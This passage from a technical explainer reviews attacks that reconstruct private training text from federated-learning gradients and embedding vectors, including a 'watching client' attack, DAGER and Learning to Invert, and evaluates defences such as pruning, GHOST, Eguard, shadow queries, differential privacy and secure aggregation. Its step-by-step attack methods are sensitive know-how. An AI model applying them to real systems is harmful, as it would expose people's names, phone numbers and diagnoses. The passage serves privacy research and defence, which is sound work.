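Here g is the embedding gradient that the proposed sentence would produce for that token, and r is the token's row in the residual. The client then checks that the same β explains the value dᵥ from the feed-forward layer.

Suppose the client proposes "keller has severe fever today". The last word is never an input to a prediction, so the check covers the other four.

| Token | Gradient from the proposed sentence | Row in the residual | Scale | Do they match? |
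|---|---|---|---|---|
| keller | (4, 8) | (1, 2) | 0.25 | Yes |
| has | (4, 4) | (3, 1) | 0.5 | No |
| severe | (2, −6) | (0.5, −1.5) | 0.25 | Yes |
| fever | (−8, 4) | (−2, 1) | 0.25 | Yes |

"Has" fails because other clients' notes also contain it and have added to its row. The attack accepts a sentence if at least three tokens pass with nearly the same scale and one of them is near the end. The last condition is meant to reject partly complete sentences. If the client had proposed "cough" instead of "fever", the gradients for "keller" and "severe" would also have changed, because each depends on how well the model predicts the words that follow.

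Words that occur in only one sentence make the best evidence, and in private text these are often names, numbers and rare diagnoses. Once the client has verified a sentence, it subtracts its gradient:

new residual = R − Σ β · (gradient of each verified sentence)

This can make more words usable as evidence. If "has" occurred in only two notes, subtracting the Keller note would leave a row that comes entirely from the other note. SOMP also subtracts the sentences it has chosen, but it picks the best available candidate each time even if that candidate is wrong, and a wrong choice would distort everything that follows.

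### A hundred sentences out of 128

In the main test, four other clients each held 32 sentences from film reviews, with up to 16 tokens per sentence. This gives up to 2,048 tokens (4 × 32 × 16), well above DAGER's limit of 768, which is Pythia-160M's hidden dimension. Some sentences may have been shorter, but the total would fall below that limit only if the sentences averaged fewer than six tokens. The batch contained only 921 distinct tokens, well within the limit of 3,072.

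The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly. Seven more passes added 49, for a total of 100 out of 128 (78.1%), and the attack accepted no wrong sentence. In other tests, it recovered 123 of 128 sentences from Enron emails and 117 of 128 from medical papers. The published examples from the emails include people's names with their phone numbers and a mention of a visit to a named doctor.

Spreading the text over more clients gave little protection. The attack recovered 43.2% of 512 film-review sentences of up to eight tokens when 64 clients held eight sentences each, and 40.8% when four clients held 128 each. It accepted no wrong sentences in either case. A server that sees only the sum of the updates could presumably run the same attack, so hiding each client's update would not stop it.

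On two Pythia models, Shrikanth and colleagues used the attack to recover at least 84% of the sentences from batches of up to 1,024 tokens in less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Recovery fell towards zero on much larger batches, of up to 65,536 tokens, because common words occur in too many sentences to serve as evidence, and the client cannot subtract anything if a pass fails to verify any text.

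### Why DAGER recovers no exact sentence here

Shrikanth and colleagues report that DAGER recovered no sentence exactly in any of their tests, even those with only 256 tokens. Petrov and colleagues had reported near-perfect recovery from batches of that size. The results differ mainly because of the last token of each sentence.

DAGER can't find the last token of a sentence in next-token training. If it recovers the first 15 tokens of a 16-token sentence, its ROUGE-1 is about 97 out of 100, but the sentence doesn't count as an exact match. Petrov and colleagues reported ROUGE scores and mainly attacked models learning to classify texts, where this problem doesn't arise. Kalikman and colleagues used next-token training but left the last token out of the scoring for every attack, so DAGER could still score well.

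The watching client can recover last tokens because it also uses the output matrix, which has a gradient for every token the model should have predicted. If a token's output row has a large gradient but the token isn't on the list of inputs, it probably ended a sentence. DAGER might be able to use the same clue.

The test conditions may also have lowered DAGER's scores. Shrikanth and colleagues counted a run as a complete failure if it reached 10 million candidates, and threw out whatever it had found. They also left out the step that discards the gradient's weakest directions, although they tried it separately on some larger batches without success. Their comparison shows that the new attack recovers complete sentences where DAGER doesn't, but DAGER's zero scores greatly understate how much text it can expose below its limit. Counting the sentences that each attack got right up to the last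 token would be a fairer comparison.

### Where the watching client fails

The full attack works only on parallel-residual models. Shrikanth and colleagues tried a reduced version on other designs, without the values from the feed-forward layer. On GPT-2, it recovered 38 of 672 sentences in the three smaller settings and none in the largest. It also accepted 19 wrong sentences, so only two-thirds of its accepted sentences were correct. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 film-review sentences.

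Long sentences are another weakness. The abstract reports exact recovery "with 100% precision", meaning that every accepted sentence was correct. That was true for short film-review sentences. On Enron emails, the attack recovered every sentence when length was capped at 16 to 48 tokens. But precision fell to 80% with a cap of 64 tokens and 66.7% with a cap of 96, where the attack also recovered far fewer sentences.

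Clipping did not affect recovery, which makes sense if it shrinks a client's whole gradient by one factor, because β can absorb the change. Recovery was also the same across 20 combinations of learning rates and numbers of local training steps. This is more surprising, because local steps change the model's parameters and the check allows only small errors, but very small steps would explain it. The attack recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the update and, in the first round, leaves little more than the entry's sign. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

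When Shrikanth and colleagues added noise to the gradients in the main test, the number of sentences the attack recovered exactly fell from 100 to zero at every noise level they tried. However, DAGER also scored zero at every noise level in the TIGER experiments, even though TIGER could still recover text from gradients with the same amount of noise. A version of the watching client's attack that ranked sentences by how closely their scales agreed, instead of rejecting every imperfect match, might recover some text from noisy gradients. It would also accept more wrong sentences, and subtracting their gradients would make the remaining real sentences harder to find.

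## Defences and what each one guarantees

Pruning, frozen embeddings, token obfuscation, Eguard and shadow queries stopped the attacks their designers tried, but they have no proof of security, so a new attack may get around them. Differential privacy and secure aggregation have proofs that hold against every attack, but they guarantee different things. Differential privacy limits what an output reveals, while secure aggregation limits who sees each client's update.

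### Pruning and compressing the gradient

A client can send less of its gradient. In gradient pruning, it keeps only the largest values, for example the top 1%, and sets the rest to zero. In sign compression, it sends only whether each value is positive or negative. Either change disrupts gradient matching, because even a perfect guess no longer produces the gradient that the attacker received.

However, an attacker can apply the same defence to gradients from its own texts and train a model to recover the words. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this with a small neural network in *Learning To Invert*. Their honest-but-curious server computes gradients for texts like the client's, prunes or compresses those gradients, and trains the network to predict the token at each position from the result. BERT's gradient has about 86 million values even with frozen embeddings, so the attacker randomly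 assigns the values to bins and gives the network only the total of each bin.

The table shows ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores out of 100 for single CoLA sentences.

| Defence | TAG | Learning to Invert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 / 6.9 | 65.2 / 44.5 |
| Sign compression | 8.8 / 0.0 | 69.9 / 49.8 |
| Pruning 99% of values | 43.3 / 6.9 | 60.1 / 38.0 |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 33.9 / 2.9 | 53.1 / 32.4 |

Anyone who tested sign compression only against TAG would have thought it nearly perfect, yet it gave no protection against the trained attack.

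The network might have scored well just by learning what CoLA sentences usually look like. To test a weaker attacker, Wu and colleagues also trained it on random sequences of words, which contain no information about normal word order. This version still had a ROUGE-2 of 73.0 on 16-token Wikipedia passages with pruning, so the word order must have come from the gradient. On CoLA, it scored only 23.1. All the text experiments used one text at a time. An attacker would probably have to retrain the network, which took about three hours, whenever the shared model had changed substantially.

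Evidence is mixed on how much pruning harms a model's performance. Gupta and colleagues report that pruning made their language models much less useful. Feng and colleagues removed 99% of the values at random and found almost no change in GPT-2's perplexity on Enron emails (11.1 before, 10.8 after). Accuracy on film reviews fell from 92% to 90% for one version of BERT, but from 89% to 71% for another.

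Feng and colleagues also report that DAGER recovered as much text from pruned gradients as from complete ones, which is surprising because pruning should distort the space that DAGER tests. In the earlier example with "fever" and "cough", the columns would no longer lie in one plane if pruning changed (2, 1, 3) to (2, 0, 3), so the test could no longer separate correct tokens from wrong ones. The pruning may not have affected the part of the gradient that DAGER reads, so the experiment needs repeating.

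### Freezing the word embeddings

Gupta and colleagues proposed leaving the embedding table unchanged during training, so that clients send no gradient for it and FILM can't use that gradient to get its word list. They found that this stopped FILM and reduced the model's performance only slightly if training started from a public model such as GPT-2. Performance fell more if training started from scratch, because the model had to keep its random embeddings.

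Freezing the embedding table doesn't stop DAGER. The attack needs only the table, which the attacker still has, and the gradient of an attention layer, which the client still sends. LAMP, GRAB and Learning to Invert also worked with frozen embeddings. Freezing does remove the word list that the 2026 attack by a watching client starts from, so it may still be worth doing when it has little downside.

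### Replacing the words before training

GHOST, which Feng and colleagues introduced in February 2026, changes the text instead of the gradient. The client replaces every token before training, in two steps:

1. For each token, it finds the 70 tokens with the closest embeddings and discards those likely to have the same meaning. For example, it discards other forms of the same word, such as "went" for "go".
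2. From the remaining candidates, it chooses replacements that keep the model's hidden states as close as possible to those of the original text.

In one example, "six" became "THREE" and "stalled" became "discouraged". An attacker can still invert the gradient but gets the replacement text. With GPT-2 on Enron sentences, DAGER's ROUGE-1 against the original text fell from 1.00 to 0.04. That score may understate the leak because ROUGE counts near-synonyms as misses, and the same example changed "ends" to "concluded".

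The researchers describe the loss of usefulness as slight, but some of their results seem to show a larger one. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92% to 82%, which more than doubled its errors. GPT-2's perplexity on Enron emails rose from 11.1 to 19.1, and Llama-2 13B's perplexity on news articles rose from 3.3 to 58.7.

Feng and colleagues also tested five strategies for attackers who knew how GHOST worked and had the complete replacement text. Four listed the original tokens that each replacement could stand for and chose one by similarity. The fifth trained a language model to turn replacement text back into ordinary text. None had a ROUGE-1 above 0.29. They did not test an attack that searches for an original text whose hidden states are close to those of the replacement. Such an attack might recover more, because GHOST chooses replacements for that closeness.

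The paper also includes a theorem about GHOST's protection, but it only sets an upper limit on how much the gradients of the original and replacement texts differ. To guarantee protection, the theorem would have to set a lower limit on that difference, or show that many original texts could lead to the same replacement.

### Training a network to protect embeddings

Random noise protects embeddings less well once an attacker learns to remove it. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, instead trained a network called Eguard to convert each embedding into a safer one of the same length. The network has two goals: to make the new vector e′ reveal little about the text x, and to keep it useful for tasks such as search. Eguard measures what the vector reveals by mutual information:

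I(x; e′) = H(x) − H(x | e′)

H(x) is the uncertainty about the text before seeing the vector, and H(x | e′) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a note could contain any of eight equally likely diagnoses, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If the vector narrows these to two, 1 bit remains, so the mutual information is 2 bits. Eguard estimates mutual information with another neural network because it can't be calculated directly for real text. The paper's formula reverses the signs of both goals, but the paper's description makes the intended signs clear.

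On film reviews embedded with T5, Eguard cut the token F1 of a GPT-2 inversion attack from 94% to 5%. Accuracy at classifying the reviews fell only slightly, from 94.3% to 93.8%. Protection and usefulness both declined on vectors from an embedding model that Eguard had not been trained on.

Liu and colleagues tested Eguard against two attackers who had access to it. One trained an inverter on protected vectors and had an F1 of about 6%. The other trained a network to undo the protection and recovered less than 8% of tokens. These scores are suspiciously low. ALGEN had a ROUGE-L of 12 out of 100 even on random vectors, because common words match by chance. An attacker who ignored the protected vector and guessed common words might therefore have beaten both, which suggests that the attackers' models were poorly trained.

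The summarisation results are another reason for doubt. Summaries generated from the protected vectors scored 38.3 on ROUGE, almost as high as the 39.6 for summaries from unprotected vectors. An attacker could train a similar decoder to learn what a private document is about, even without recovering its wording.

### Storing questions instead of documents

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, September 2026), written by much of the GHOST team, proposes another defence for search systems. For each document, a language model writes ten queries that the document could answer. The system stores the vectors of these queries in random order and discards the document's own vector. When a user's question is close to a stored query, the system uses a separate list to find which document to fetch.

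Without a defence, vec2text had an average ROUGE-1 of 0.91 across ten collections of texts cut to 32 tokens. Noise with σ = 0.01 lowered this to 0.40, and shadow queries to 0.27. Shadow queries reduced search quality (NDCG@10) by an average of only 0.016, but the effect ranged from a gain of 0.038 on scientific claims to a loss of 0.075 on arguments. On full-length scientific abstracts, shadow queries raised NDCG@10 from 0.59 to 0.65, but the researchers didn't test how much text an attacker could recover from these.

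The queries themselves had an average ROUGE-1 of 0.28 against their documents, almost the same as the attacker's 0.27, so Vec2text probably recovered most of what each query had in common with its document. The lower recovery score therefore does not show that the stored vectors are hard to invert. A query can be sensitive too, for example if it asks about a named patient's diagnosis.

An attacker who knew about the defence did better, with an average ROUGE-1 of 0.34 and a maximum of 0.45 on one collection. The attacker looked for the ten vectors most likely to belong to the same document, inverted each one, and asked a language model to combine the results. The attacker still had to guess which queries belonged together. If the attacker also stole the list that links queries to documents, the random order would give no protection.

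### How differential privacy limits every attack

Differential privacy makes an output almost equally likely with or without any one record. An algorithm M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs Z:

Pr[M(D) ∈ Z] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ Z]

Smaller values of ε, the privacy budget, give stronger protection. DP-SGD, a common training method, first limits the length of each record's gradient. If the limit is 1 and a gradient has length 5, the algorithm multiplies the gradient by 0.2. It then adds random noise in proportion to the limit.

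Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, turned this guarantee into a limit on reconstruction:

chance of success ≤ e^ε · κ

Here κ is the attacker's chance of guessing the secret before seeing the output. If the algorithm ran without the secret record, its output would reveal nothing new about the secret, so the attacker's chance would be at most κ. Including the record can multiply the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. That applies to the outputs that lead the attacker to the right answer, so the attacker's chance is at most e^ε κ. This bound holds for any attack, even if the attacker knows every other record. It also covers approximate reconstructions, if κ is the chance of guessing equally closely in advance.

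For a random four-digit PIN, κ is 1 in 10,000.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible chance of recovering the PIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 30% |
| 10 | 22,026 | No limit below 100% |

A real attack may succeed far less often than these limits allow. The limits depend as much on how easy the secret is to guess as on ε. With a random password of 12 letters and digits, the limit at ε = 8 is less than one in 10¹⁷. But if people choose their own PINs and the attacker's best guess is right 5% of the time, the limit at ε = 3 is 100%. For a diagnosis that is equally likely to be present or absent, the formula guarantees nothing once ε exceeds 0.69.

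Training usually uses Gaussian noise, which gives a slightly weaker guarantee with a second parameter, δ, that is added to the attacker's maximum chance of success. The privacy budget must cover every round of training, because an attacker can combine what it learns from different rounds. The guarantee does not hold against an attacker who sees the output before noise is added. If clients send clean gradients and the server adds the noise, the server can still attack the gradients it receives.

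### One sentence, one person or a repeated secret

The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If it is one sentence, the algorithm hides whether any single sentence was in the training data. A secret that occurs in k sentences has weaker protection, because removing it means changing k records:

chance of success ≤ e^(kε) · κ

At ε = 1 per sentence, an attacker's chance of recovering a PIN that occurs in one sentence is at most 0.03%. That limit rises to 0.2% if the same person mentions the PIN in three sentences, and to 30% if they mention it in eight. A hospital that reports ε = 1 per sentence may therefore guarantee very little to a patient whose rare diagnosis appears throughout a long record.

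If one record contains everything a person contributed, the limit stays at 0.03% however often that person repeats the PIN. This usually makes the model less accurate, because the algorithm has to hide a larger contribution. The protection still applies to the contributor, who may not be the person the text is about. If eight employees each email the same door code, the code is in eight records and the limit is again 30%. Similarly, if each doctor's hospital notes were one record, a patient would be more exposed if several doctors wrote about them.

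### Comparing privacy budgets with real attacks

It is hard to tell from ε alone how much text a known attack would recover. Faustini and colleagues measured this in 2025 by running LAMP and Decepticons on gradients with different amounts of noise. The table shows LAMP's average ROUGE-L on BERT.

| ε | CoLA | SST-2 film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
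| 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

Decepticons was even more sensitive, with its ROUGE-L on CoLA with GPT-2 falling from 0.69 to 0.03 at ε = 1,000,000. At ε = 100, the formal limit is too weak to protect even the 12-character password, but neither attack recovered more than fragments of short sentences.

This gap exists partly because the formal limit covers the best possible attacker, while LAMP and Decepticons, unlike TIGER, were not designed to handle noise. An organisation that chose ε = 100 because LAMP failed at that setting would be relying on a test result, as would one that chose GHOST or Eguard.

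The experiments are weaker evidence of how much such noise would reduce accuracy. On film reviews, accuracy fell from above 80% without noise to below 70% with the most noise. But Faustini and colleagues trained only the top parts of the models in those tests, which for GPT-2 meant 3,072 of about 124 million parameters. The attacks used gradients from other layers. Training the whole model with the same noise could affect accuracy differently.

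One attempt to calibrate the noise added to gradients used membership inference attacks. Most of these attacks did little better than chance even without noise, so they could not show how much protection the noise added. If such an attack fails, that is therefore only weak evidence that a gradient is safe to share.

### What secure aggregation hides

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz et al., 2016) describes a way for a server to add up clients' updates without seeing any of them separately. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum.

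The table applies this to the three hospitals from the first example, whose gradient values for one parameter were 4, −1 and 3.

| Hospital | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10 with B, −7 with C | 7 |
| B | −1 | −10 with A, +5 with C | −6 |
| C | 3 | +7 with A, −5 with B | 5 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server gets the correct sum of 6, but the messages don't reveal what any hospital contributed. Real systems draw the masks from such a wide range that each message looks random on its own. They also need a way to remove leftover masks when a client disconnects. Gupta and colleagues note that cryptographic methods like this often slow training and need special preparation.

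The proof covers only what the server learns beyond the sum, not what the sum itself reveals. Wu and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on images still worked on combined gradients. The guarantee also depends on several clients being honest. If the server secretly controls hospitals B and C, it can subtract their values from the sum and obtain A's exactly.

Other clients also learn the sum, because they all receive the updated model. Hospital A can still subtract its own value from the sum, just as it could without secure aggregation, and the 2026 attack by a watching client needs no more than that. Giving each user a separate agent memory leaves a similar gap, since it keeps out other users but not malicious tools.

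Differential privacy can limit what the sum reveals, and secure aggregation can reduce how much noise each client has to add. Suppose the chosen ε requires noise with standard deviation 1 in the sum. If 100 clients each add independent noise with standard deviation 0.1, the total is √100 × 0.1 = 1. The server sees only the sum, which already contains all the required noise, so clients don't have to trust the server to add any. But if 50 of the clients share their noise values with an attacker, the attacker can subtract them, leaving noise with standard deviation of about 0.71. To keep the same guarantee against that many dishonest clients, each client would have to add about 0.14.
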